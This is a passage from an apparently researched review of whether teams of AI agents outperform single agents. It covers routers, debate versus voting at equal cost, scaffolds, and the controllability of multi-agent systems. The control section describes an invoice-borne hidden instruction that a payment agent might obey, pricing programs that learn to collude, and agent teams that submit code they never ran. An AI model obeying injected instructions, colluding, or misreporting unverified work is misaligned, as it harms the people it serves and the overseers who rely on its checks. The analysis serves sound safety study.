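The strongest general model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to support a great many specialised agents. They say specialists could remain slightly cheaper even if the price of the strongest models fell a lot. Progress would then depend increasingly on routers, which send each task to a suitable agent.

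Suppose a router sends 90% of a company's input to Muse Ember and the rest to Claude Fable 5.2. At the prices given earlier, the average per million tokens is:

0.9 × $0.10 + 0.1 × $8 = $0.89

This saves 89%, provided the router is free and Muse Ember does its share of the work well enough. If the router is itself a model that processes everything at $0.10 per million tokens, the average rises to $0.99, still a large saving.

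But about 90% of the $0.89 goes to Fable, which handles only the hardest tenth of the work. The company still depends on the expensive model for whatever the cheap one can't do. This is good evidence that many models will coexist, but much weaker evidence that general capability will first come from combining them.

#### What would have to happen first

A group has, in one sense, an unfair advantage over a single agent in reaching AGI first, because it can always hand the whole job to its best member. If little is lost in the handover, the best group is at least as capable as the best single agent. The important question is then how far ahead the group gets and for how long. The hypothesis is an important forecast if a patchwork becomes general five years before any one agent, but if the lead is only two weeks, most of the credit belongs to whoever trained the best member.

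Tomašev and colleagues describe what could widen the gap, but don't estimate it. Agents need shared ways to communicate, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. Companies also have to reorganise before they benefit, much as factories did when they adopted electricity. While connecting agents remains expensive, the network will be sparse and a patchwork AGI less likely. If it becomes nearly free, the network could grow very fast.

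The change could also come suddenly if someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at finding the right agent for each task. The orchestrator would resemble the new manager in Minsky's account of the child and the water, since all the abilities would already exist. A patchwork might even form without an orchestrator, if agents find one another and buy the skills they lack.

The hypothesis relies on two advantages that conflict. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents may coordinate well because they can be copies of one base model, but they also expect a group to succeed because its members have complementary skills. Copies share their base model's gaps, and giving them different tools can fill only some of those gaps.

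It may also be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true, because a network's membership changes from day to day, which makes it harder to test than a single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents are forming. They would still count a network that hires people for narrow jobs, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. Without that condition the hypothesis would be trivial, because a company that employs people and uses AI can already do almost anything people can do.

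### Collectives among the pathways to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, in a report first released in June 2026, consider groups whose members are already AGIs. They list four pathways to superintelligence: scaling up models, new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents, and AI that improves AI research. They don't rank these by likelihood, but their emphasis has changed. An earlier summary listed groups last and called scaling the most promising pathway at present. The revised summary lists groups third and says that future progress may come mainly from groups and from AI that improves AI research, since the money, hardware or data needed for scaling may run short.

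The change is at most a cautious endorsement. Genewein and colleagues say that only scaling has a historical record from which to extrapolate, and they call for research into how a group's ability grows with its size. Their report is also not independent support for the patchwork hypothesis, because both come from Google DeepMind and share an author, Matija Franklin.

The strongest argument for groups is that they are easy to enlarge. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continues for five years, the same budget will pay for about a thousand times as many copies of today's models. The main obstacle is that larger groups need more coordination. Cheaper computation also helps the single-model route by letting people run larger models.

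They also describe how a group might keep improving through division of labour. Specialists do the same work with fewer resources, freeing some for more agents, and a larger group can support still narrower specialists. Human societies developed partly in this way. But division of labour may matter much less for AI, because a general model can switch jobs when someone changes its prompt, whereas a surgeon needs years of training and can't easily become a tax lawyer.

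### A theorem about routed specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to have proved that specialists are better. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that a router with a set of specialists learns "exponentially" more efficiently than one general model.

Liao and colleagues' main argument is about dimensions, the numbers needed to describe an input. A photograph may contain millions of numbers, but if every photograph shows the same car, a few numbers for angle, distance and lighting describe almost all the differences. They assume that the inputs for each task vary in only *d* dimensions, while the inputs for all tasks together lie in a space of *D* dimensions, where *D* is much larger than *d*.

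More dimensions make learning harder because examples spread out. To halve the distance between neighbouring examples, a learner needs twice as many on a line, four times as many in a square, eight times as many in a cube and 2^*D* times as many in *D* dimensions. If the error is proportional to that distance, a single learner with *N* examples has an error of about *N*^(−1/*D*). Each of *K* specialists gets *N*/*K* examples but has to cover only *d* dimensions. Liao and colleagues add up the specialists' errors, simplify, and divide by the single learner's error:

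specialists' error / single learner's error ≈ *K* · *N*^(1/*D* − 1/*d*)

The specialists do better if the ratio is below 1. The exponent is negative because *d* is smaller than *D*, so the ratio falls as *N* grows. It falls as a power of *N*, though, so "exponentially" overstates the rate.

Take ten tasks, with *D* = 100, *d* = 10 and a million examples:

10 × (10^6)^(0.01 − 0.1) = 10 × 10^(−0.54) ≈ 2.9

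By this formula, the specialists' error is almost three times the single learner's. The specialists' error is lower only with more than about 10^11 examples.

But this result is unfair to the specialists, because the factor *K* comes from adding their errors. A router sends each question to only one specialist, so the expected error is an average. Using an average and dropping the simplification gives a ratio of 0.36 in the example, which clearly favours the specialists. Adding the errors makes more sense for a chain of agents, as in the financial report, where a mistake by any agent can spoil the result.

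#### A single learner that uses the structure

The corrected formula still depends on a very weak single learner. With a million examples its error falls only to 0.87, and reaching 0.5 would take 2^100 examples, or about 10^30. Real networks do far better. A standard colour image for an image classifier has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Under the formula, halving the error would take 2^150,528 times as many images, yet networks learn to classify such images from about a million.

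They can do this because real images have structure that a single learner can use. Even a program that only finds the most similar question in its records and copies the answer can use structure. If the ten tasks are clearly different, the most similar record to a tax question will be another tax question. The program then learns about tax from 100,000 examples in ten dimensions, exactly as the tax specialist does, without a router or specialists.

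The example gives four different answers, depending on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Specialists' error | Single learner's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues' simplified formula | 2.51 | 0.87 | 2.9 |
| Average error, single learner ignores structure | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Average error, single learner uses structure | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| The same, but all the tasks are really one task | 0.32 | 0.25 | 1.26 |

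In the last row the single learner wins because it trains on all one million examples, while each specialist trains on only a tenth of them. Real tasks lie somewhere between the last two rows. Liao and colleagues consider overlapping tasks but conclude that overlap only shrinks the specialists' advantage. They leave out what a single learner gains by applying what it learns on one task to another.

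They also argue that one model has to compromise because tasks interfere with one another. But the argument about dimensions assumes a model large enough to fit all its training data perfectly, and such a model need not compromise on that data. It can use different weights for tax questions and chess problems, as a mixture of experts does. Liao and colleagues reasonably cite the success of mixture-of-experts models as support for routing, but that success equally supports building one system with specialised parts.

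#### The cost of routing

The ratio also assumes that routing takes no compute and is always correct. Liao and colleagues analyse this assumption separately by multiplying how often the router chooses wrongly by the average loss from a wrong choice. Both grow with the number of specialists. Choosing between a tax specialist and a chess specialist is easier than choosing among a thousand kinds of lawyer. A question about a divorced couple's shared company, for example, may not belong to any one legal specialty.

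For a neural-network router, they bound the error rate by a constant times √(*K*/*N*), where *N* is now the number of examples used to train the router. The constant is large because it grows with the size of the network. Under the theorems they cite, a router with a million weights and ten specialists could need more than ten trillion examples before the bound guaranteed anything. Routers work much better than that in practice, but the bound can't show that their errors are small enough to ignore.

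Liao and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of specialists, because adding more reduces the learning error but increases the routing error. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their formula, in which the learning error is proportional to *K*. Both errors would then rise with more specialists, and the best number would be one. To get the intended result, they would need to show that dividing the work further also lowers *d* by enough to outweigh the increase in *K*.

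Finally, Liao and colleagues extend the result to agents that pass work to one another, where errors can grow with each handover. If each of five handovers multiplies an error by 1.5, the final error is 7.6 times as large. An agent that checks the work can reduce the error. They say that specialists still win eventually if the network is well designed, by which they mean that the total amplification is finite. Almost any finite network without loops meets that condition, including networks that would need an impractical amount of data to win. Liao and colleagues blame the failures of existing teams on poorly designed connections. They may be right, but measured comparisons with single agents would be much better evidence than the theorem.

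## Teams of agents and single agents measured at equal cost

Researchers have often compared teams with single agents, but most early comparisons were unfair. Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make ten model calls, while the single agent in these comparisons usually made one. If the team scored higher, the discussion may have helped, or the team may have benefited only from having more attempts.

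Majority voting, which takes the most common of several independent answers, also makes more attempts but without discussion. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote of five samples will be right 68% of the time. On a harder question that the model gets right only 40% of the time, the vote will be right 32% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one. A team has to beat a vote that costs the same to show that its members gain anything from talking.

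### The cost of a debate

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the size of that vote. In a debate, *K* agents answer a question separately in the first round. In every later round, each agent reads the question again along with the others' latest answers, and then writes a new answer. After *T* rounds, the debate has used as many tokens as this number of independent samples:

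*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes. If the question takes 500 tokens and the answer another 500, *r* is 0.5. With five agents and two rounds, the count goes as follows:

1. Five agents answer twice each, which costs as much as 10 samples.
2. In the second round each of the five agents reads four answers, so together they read 20.
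3. An answer is half as long as a whole sample, so this reading costs as much as another 10 samples.

The fair comparison for this debate is therefore a vote over 20 samples. Token use grows quickly with team size because each agent reads every other agent's output. Ten agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 65 samples.

Systems that use the same number of tokens can differ in price and speed. Developers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. If written tokens cost five times as much, the debate among five agents costs the same as about 13 samples. The debate also takes longer, since the second round can't start until the first has finished, whereas a program can draw all the samples for a vote at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi wants researchers to record six resources, including money, time and the use of tools, and to declare, before they see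 the results, which ones they are matching.

The team and the single agent don't always need exactly equal amounts of the matched resource. Anyone who claims that the team is better has to give the single agent at least as much as the team gets. But if the single agent performs better with less, it doesn't need to be given more.

Results from Choi and colleagues (2025), which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, show how much the choice of comparison matters. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a debate among five agents had an average accuracy of 0.715, better than a single answer (0.670) but worse than a vote of five (0.747). The five votes were the debaters' own first answers, given before they had read anyone else's, so skipping the discussion would have used less computation and raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

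A simple model shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability *u*, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability *v*. If a share *p* of the agents are right, that share changes by:

(1 − *p*)*u* − *pv*

This is negative when *p* is above *u*/(*u* + *v*). With *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% improves to 66%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 78% because few wrong agents are left to correct. Real agents' chances of switching depend on how many of the others disagree with them, so the model is only a rough guide.

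### Tran and Kiela's information argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a more general reason to expect single agents to do well. Imagine that one agent reads a 300-page case file and writes a one-page summary, and a second agent names the culprit from the summary alone. The summary can't contain more information about the culprit than the file, because everything relevant in it came from the file. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages between agents, then:

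I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The best possible guess from the file is therefore at least as good as the best possible guess from the summary. Someone who has the file can always write the same summary and ignore the rest.

The proof is correct, but real models don't make the best possible use of what they read, so there are exceptions. A model may overlook an important sentence in a long file, and a summary that includes it can help even though the summary contains less information than the file. The evidence may also be split between agents, so that an agent can learn something from a message that it couldn't learn any other way.

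Extra computation is another exception. The text of a maths problem may determine the answer completely, but a model still has to work it out, and a team that does more work may do better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes a similar point about agents that all receive the same prompt. Their messages can't add information, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a debate or a vote makes better use of the same number of tokens, which only experiments can show.

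Tran and Kiela ran such an experiment with questions that require several facts in a row, such as where the mother of a film's director was born. They used four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families and tried five kinds of team. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons before giving its answer, and the members of a team had to share them. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers handled the steps in order, and another agent combined the results. In the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other before a third gave the final answer. The average accuracies were:

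| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams won only at 100 tokens, too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. Above that, the single agent clearly beat the sequential team, but its lead over debate shrank to less than a point, so "outperform" in the paper's title is too strong for that comparison. However, the single agent used far fewer thinking tokens than the teams, because the limit was a maximum and the systems didn't have to use all of it.

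The debate also scored higher than the single agent in some comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, the debate scored 47.0% on the harder set of questions and the single agent scored 41.9%. Part of that gap came from the single agent stopping early. When Tran and Kiela told it to list ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%.

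They also read the reasoning of the sequential team and the single agent. When only the team was right, it had usually considered more people and places than the single agent. When only the single agent was right, the team had typically drifted away from the question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72.

Tran and Kiela tested the exception for badly used contexts by damaging the text that one model received. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team did clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Long documents at work usually resemble text with irrelevant sentences more than text with random tokens, so this is fairly weak evidence that teams help with them. The experiment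 also used no tools, which is a serious gap because most commercial agents depend on them.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents with tools. The current version of their study covers 260 configurations, made up of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks, and five ways of organising the agents. (One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.) Besides the single agent, they tried independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined together, a centralised team with an orchestrator, a decentralised team that debated, and a hybrid of the last two. The percentages below are relative to the single agent's score:

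| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
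| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On average, the teams scored 0.3% lower than the single agents, but the results varied too much for that average to describe them well. The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on its operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and explored less.

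The Minecraft tasks were short chains in which each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could see both immediately. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the agents' messages used up tokens that the team needed for the task.

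In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, teams appear to have used more computation than single agents, although the paper describes the comparison as matched in computation. Every system had the same maximum number of steps in total, but by the paper's own figures single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often, but single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the centralised teams must have used far more tokens.

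This weakens the positive results more than the negative ones, because a team that uses more resources and still does worse has clearly lost. The 80.8% gain on financial tasks (28 percentage points) may partly reflect extra work. Still, the single agents were free to take more steps and didn't, much as coding agents stop early in long searches for better programs. If dividing the job makes the agents keep working, that is a real advantage, but an outer loop that uses fewer resources might achieve the same. Kim and colleagues didn't include majority voting, so their results don't show how much repeated attempts would have helped.

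The pattern they consider most reliable is that teams help less when the single agent is already good. They say extra agents usually don't help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they checked, but those came from only two benchmarks with 20 tasks each. Part of the pattern could also be chance. If a single agent gets lucky on 20 tasks, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down, even if teamwork had no effect.

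In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the journal version of the study, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That seems right. If the threshold holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for more of today's tasks, but people will also give those models harder tasks on which a single agent again succeeds less than 45% of the time.

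### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected 516 team configurations from nine studies and checked what each team had been compared with. On average, the teams scored 3.2 points lower than a single answer and 5.1 points lower than repeated sampling. Where the researchers had matched a resource or set a shared limit, the difference was 1.2 points. In 123 comparisons that reported both baselines, the team beat the single answer, but in 53 of these it did not beat repeated sampling.

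In eight of the nine studies, single agents did better on average than teams when they could sample repeatedly or when both had the same limit. In the ninth, teams scored 2 points higher, but costs were only roughly similar and were not matched on each question.

These averages describe the nine studies and can't show how often teams help in general. Six of the studies were sceptical tests of claims about teams, and one of them supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The audit also isn't independent of the experiments above, because it includes results from Tran and Kiela and from Kim and colleagues. It includes only 18 configurations from Kim and colleagues, on software bugs and command-line tasks, so the large gains in financial analysis aren't in the average.

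But papers that introduce a new kind of team have the opposite bias. According to the audit, a method by Ke and colleagues gained 8.9 points over the rivals in their own paper but lost 2.4 points in a later test.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that teams designed by programs consistently scored lower than majority voting while costing up to ten times as much. It also found many complicated parts in the designs that did nothing useful. On one dataset, teams designed by experts did better and cost less, so the poor results were due at least partly to the automated design. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cautions that the study used the highest single-agent scores as its baseline, which favours the single agent.

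A team of agents doesn't necessarily outperform a single agent, even with more computation. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated household tasks in which evolutionary search improved the instructions for one agent and for a team of three. Both scored 73.9%, even when the team had two to three times as much computation. The search raised the success rate on one of the hardest kinds of task from 11% to 44%.

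The results are more favourable in *MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for combining models. Most of its methods beat models working alone in 61% of the combinations of model and dataset, and the best gained up to 25.8%. However, the comparison doesn't give both sides an equal budget, so these figures don't separate the effect of collaboration from that of extra computation.

### When the evidence is split

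Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiments compared debate with voting, both when all the agents saw the same evidence and when it was split among them. On 250 exam questions with shared evidence, five copies of a small Llama model debated for three rounds and got 56.7% right. A vote over 16 answers got 58.1% right and used fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the debaters all gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

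The second task should have suited a team. Five agents had to choose one of four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further facts that favoured the right one. To find the right candidate, they had to share what they knew. The results were:

| System | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 30, each sample with part of the evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
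| Debate, each agent with part of the evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debating worked better than voting, because a vote can only repeat the mistake that the shared facts lead to. But the debaters did worse than random guessing among the four candidates, and worse than debaters who received irrelevant messages. They rarely mentioned all their private facts, and every agent did so in only 6% of the questions. Most began by naming the wrong candidate and then confirmed one another's choice.

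The experiment used one small model, and stronger agents may share information much better. It shows that agents need to communicate when the evidence is split among them, but that their communication may not work. The last row also suggests that anyone who can put all the evidence in one place should usually do that before building a team.

### Varied agents and copies

Most teams in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two diverse agents could match or beat 16 copies. They varied the underlying models and the personas, which are instructions to reason as a particular kind of person.

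They explain the result by counting "effective channels", or independent sources of evidence. Two agents that reason in almost the same way make up one channel, and two that reason differently make up two. In their model, the share of the original uncertainty that remains after *K* channels is at most:

(1 − *α*)^*K*

Here *α* is the chance that a new channel supplies missing evidence. If *α* is 0.4, one channel leaves up to 60% of the uncertainty and two leave up to 36%. Sixteen copies that nearly always reason alike might amount to only 1.5 channels, which would leave up to 46%. The formula explains why adding copies soon stops helping, but it can't be used to predict how many channels a given team has.

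The experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. On a set of school maths problems, giving the agents different personas raised the accuracy of votes by 1 to 4 points, depending on group size, and the accuracy of a debate among eight agents by 10 points. Even so, varied agents were more accurate when they voted than when they debated at every group size tested, and voting needed fewer calls, so the benefit of variety does not necessarily come from discussion.

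Variety can also lower a team's score if some members are much weaker. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and two novices are right on 60%, all independently. A majority vote of the three is right on 79%, so the expert does better alone. Something like this happened when Kim and colleagues mixed models of different strengths in 13 teams for web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

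Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise found that combining a Llama model with a Qwen model made their errors less similar but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. The finding that two varied agents can match 16 copies is good evidence against adding more copies, but a better team needs members that are both different and about equally capable.

### The teams that companies use

Companies deploy teams of agents despite these results. Anthropic, for example, built a research system in which an orchestrator sends sub-agents to search for information in parallel. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic argued in 2025 that much of the advantage of such teams comes from using more computation. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that such teams use 15 times as many tokens. That figure is relative to an ordinary chat, so it doesn't show how many more tokens a team uses than a single agent doing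 the same research.

A law firm that would lose thousands of dollars by missing a precedent can reasonably pay $15 rather than $1 for a thorough report, but it should still ask whether a single agent would have produced as good a report for $15. Majority voting can't be used for this comparison, because no two reports are the same. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a different baseline for such tasks, in which several agents write reports independently and one final call reads and combines them. A more complicated team structure is useful only if it produces better reports than this baseline at equal cost.

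Time is another reason to use a team. If a job takes one agent 500 hours, and dividing it among 50 agents adds 20% to the total work, the team will finish in 12 hours. In an equal-cost comparison, the extra 20% counts against the team, but finishing nearly three weeks earlier doesn't count in its favor.

Porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to another programming language is a job that suits a team of agents. About 50 agent workflows ran in parallel. Agents can translate many of a large program's files separately and check their work against the old program's behavior. The job resembles the financial tasks, which divided naturally, more than the Minecraft tasks, in which every step depended on the last. The port shows that parallel agents can complete a large job, but nobody ran a matched project with a single agent, so we don't know whether they did it at the lowest cost.

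Coding work doesn't always divide so well among agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code performed worse than one alone. If one agent changes what a function returns while another is writing code that uses the old version, the program will fail even if each agent does its own part correctly. Translating existing files avoids some of these conflicts because the old program already defines how its parts fit together.

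Tests with general models may also understate what teams can do, because developers can train a model to direct sub-agents. If they reward this orchestrator for the final result, it learns which tasks to divide and which to do itself. A well-trained orchestrator wouldn't assign an agent to look up a recipe that it could already see. Tran and Kiela cite work on learned orchestration by Ke and colleagues (2026), which found that the gains depend on the structure of the task and on how the agents check their results. Such training also makes it harder to divide credit between the two routes, because the skill of running a team then belongs to a single model trained as a whole by gradient descent.

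### Whether a scaffold's advantage lasts

A scaffold that improves today's models may become unnecessary when better ones arrive. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for example, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Early in 2026, a system built around existing models scored 72.9% on them, and within days Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

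Deep Think quickly overtook the scaffold, but Google had built some of the same method into it. Google describes Deep Think as a mode that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers, as many scaffolds do. The two scores also don't come from an equal-cost comparison, so they don't show which approach was more efficient.

Developers can also move the benefits of a team into a model's weights. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026) describes training single models on what a group of them produced together. Across 15 tasks and seven ways of collaborating, the single models improved by 8.0% on average, and each could then do part of the group's work without running the other models. When the improved models worked together again, they did 14.9% better than the original group. A single model can therefore catch up with a particular team, but training it may also improve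 the next team.

A scaffold, the software around a model, can still matter a great deal when the model is very strong. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the solver has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold that the foundation uses to compare different companies' models. On the same day it scored 99.9%, about 37 points higher, with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

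Better models made an even larger difference over a few months. The best verified score rose from 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 to 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness in September. A scaffold that added 37 points in March would have given a model a large lead then, but by September the leading model would have beaten that score on the standard harness.

The two harnesses differed in how they managed context, so the result is better evidence for scaffolds than for teams. It fits Tran and Kiela's exception for agents that make poor use of what they have read, and it suggests that fixing this doesn't always require a second agent. A future model may manage its context well enough without OpenAI's features. Other parts of a scaffold are harder to replace by training, because they give the model access to something outside it. For example, a hospital's model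 will still need permission to read a patient's records and a connection to the database that holds them, however capable it becomes.

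## Whether a system of many agents is easier to control

Permissions like the hospital's also help control a model, because it can't leak records it can't open. Such limits are central to Drexler's argument that a collection of AI services would be safer than one general agent.

### Drexler's case for services

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through four AI services. One reads invoices, one compares them with orders, one approves them and one sends the money. Such a system could have all five features that Drexler relies on:

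1. Each task is bounded. The reader has finished with an invoice once it has copied out the figures.
2. Each service has only the information and resources it needs. The reader can't reach the bank account.
3. People can read what passes between the services. The reader sends a form with a supplier, an amount and an order number.
4. The parts are replaceable. If the reader is bad at handwriting, the company can buy a different one.
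5. Separate systems check one another. A reader from another developer can process the same invoices, and an employee can look at any on which the two disagree.

These features help with the four tests of control to different degrees:

| Feature | Predict | Inspect | Correct or stop | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded tasks | Limits what a service works on | No help | The service stops when the task ends | Limits the period to search |
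| Limited access | Rules out actions that need other access | No help | Operators can withdraw access | Rules out services that lacked the access |
| Readable messages | Little help | Shows what a service reported, but not why | Gives people a place to block a mistake | Shows where an error first appeared |
| Replaceable parts | Engineers can test a part alone | No help | Engineers can swap a faulty part | Swapping parts one at a time can locate a fault |
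| Separate checks | Disagreement warns of errors | Gives a second opinion, but no reasons | Can stop a bad result before anyone uses it | Shows which stage to examine |

Dividing a system into many agents helps inspection least, because each service may be as opaque inside as any other neural network. Drexler accepts this but argues that people can control an opaque system by controlling its inputs and outputs.

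Most of these features don't require many systems. A company could also give a single agent a bounded task, keep a log and have another model check the result. Dividing the work helps most by limiting what each agent can access. An agent that did the whole job would read documents from strangers while it had access to the bank account, so a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice and the agent might obey it. With four services, the one that reads the invoice can't move money, and its form has no field for instructions.

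However, limits on access matter more than they did in 2019 because base models are now cheap to adapt. A specialist trained only to read invoices would have lacked the knowledge to do much else. A service built on a general model has that knowledge, and mainly the limits on its access keep it to its task. Drexler argued that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, as in translation, where knowing about the world improves the result. That may be right, but a flaw in the limits is much more serious if the invoice reader also knows how to break into computers.

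Drexler claims only that AI services would mitigate the problems of controlling AGI. He warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and says researchers still need to study how to prevent a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

### Failures between agents

A system of agents can do harm even if every agent in it passes its own tests. Suppose one agent is allowed to tell callers each employee's job title, and another is allowed to publish average pay by job title. Neither agent alone reveals anyone's salary, but a caller who uses both can work out what the company's only lawyer earns.

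Testing combinations of agents quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If engineers arrange the same agents in a chain, they have only 99 direct connections to test.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) reports that Hammond and colleagues (2025) divided the failures of systems of many agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have the same aim but get in each other's way. For example, two warehouse agents may each notice that a product is running out and order a full replacement. In a conflict, their aims differ. If two shops' agents compete for delivery slots, each may book slots it doesn't need so that the other can't have them.

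Collusion means that agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check each other. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. If two petrol stations used such programs, both owners might welcome the higher prices, so training the programs to follow their owners' wishes more closely would not help drivers.

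Drexler thinks people can easily disrupt collusion. He was writing about advanced AI systems that answer questions, and whoever runs those can choose which systems to consult and what each one knows. Nobody has the same power over two petrol stations with different owners. So the pricing research doesn't refute him, but it shows that keeping agents from talking to each other isn't always enough to prevent collusion.

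Cemri and colleagues (2025) looked at failures inside teams of language-model agents. As Kim and colleagues report, they identified 14 failure modes, which fall into three categories:

- The specification is faulty. For example, nobody told the agents when to stop.
- The agents are misaligned with one another. One may ignore what another has found.
- Verification fails. The team may submit a program that it never ran.

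Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who read the record of a failed run can therefore usually agree on what went wrong, which is encouraging for tracing faults. Only the second category is specific to teams, because a single agent can also get bad instructions or skip a check.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues measured whether errors spread differently in their four kinds of team. Their measure of "error amplification" estimates, from the tokens in each team's records, how much extra work failures of coordination cause. The last two columns of the table come from the average success rates they report:

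| Organisation | Error amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised debate | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Central orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The independent teams failed 18% more often than single agents. The figure of 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agents already failed more than half of their tasks. Error amplification also had no significant relationship with performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measures.

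The independent teams also had no way to compare or vote on their answers, so the results are good evidence that a team needs some check. The results are much weaker evidence that the check has to be central, because the teams that debated failed slightly less often than those with an orchestrator.

An orchestrator did reduce some kinds of error. Single agents left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8.3%. Adding more communication channels increased coordination failures, such as agents misreading a message or claiming the same job. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which added debate.

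A central orchestrator also gives people one place to monitor the team and stop it. But a fault in the orchestrator can affect every agent, and if the orchestrator is also the only checker, nothing else will catch the fault.

### Why copies are poor checks on one another

The obvious remedy is a second checker, but its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 1,000 invoices contain a fault, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 10 invoices. If they always miss the same ones, both will miss 100, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is:

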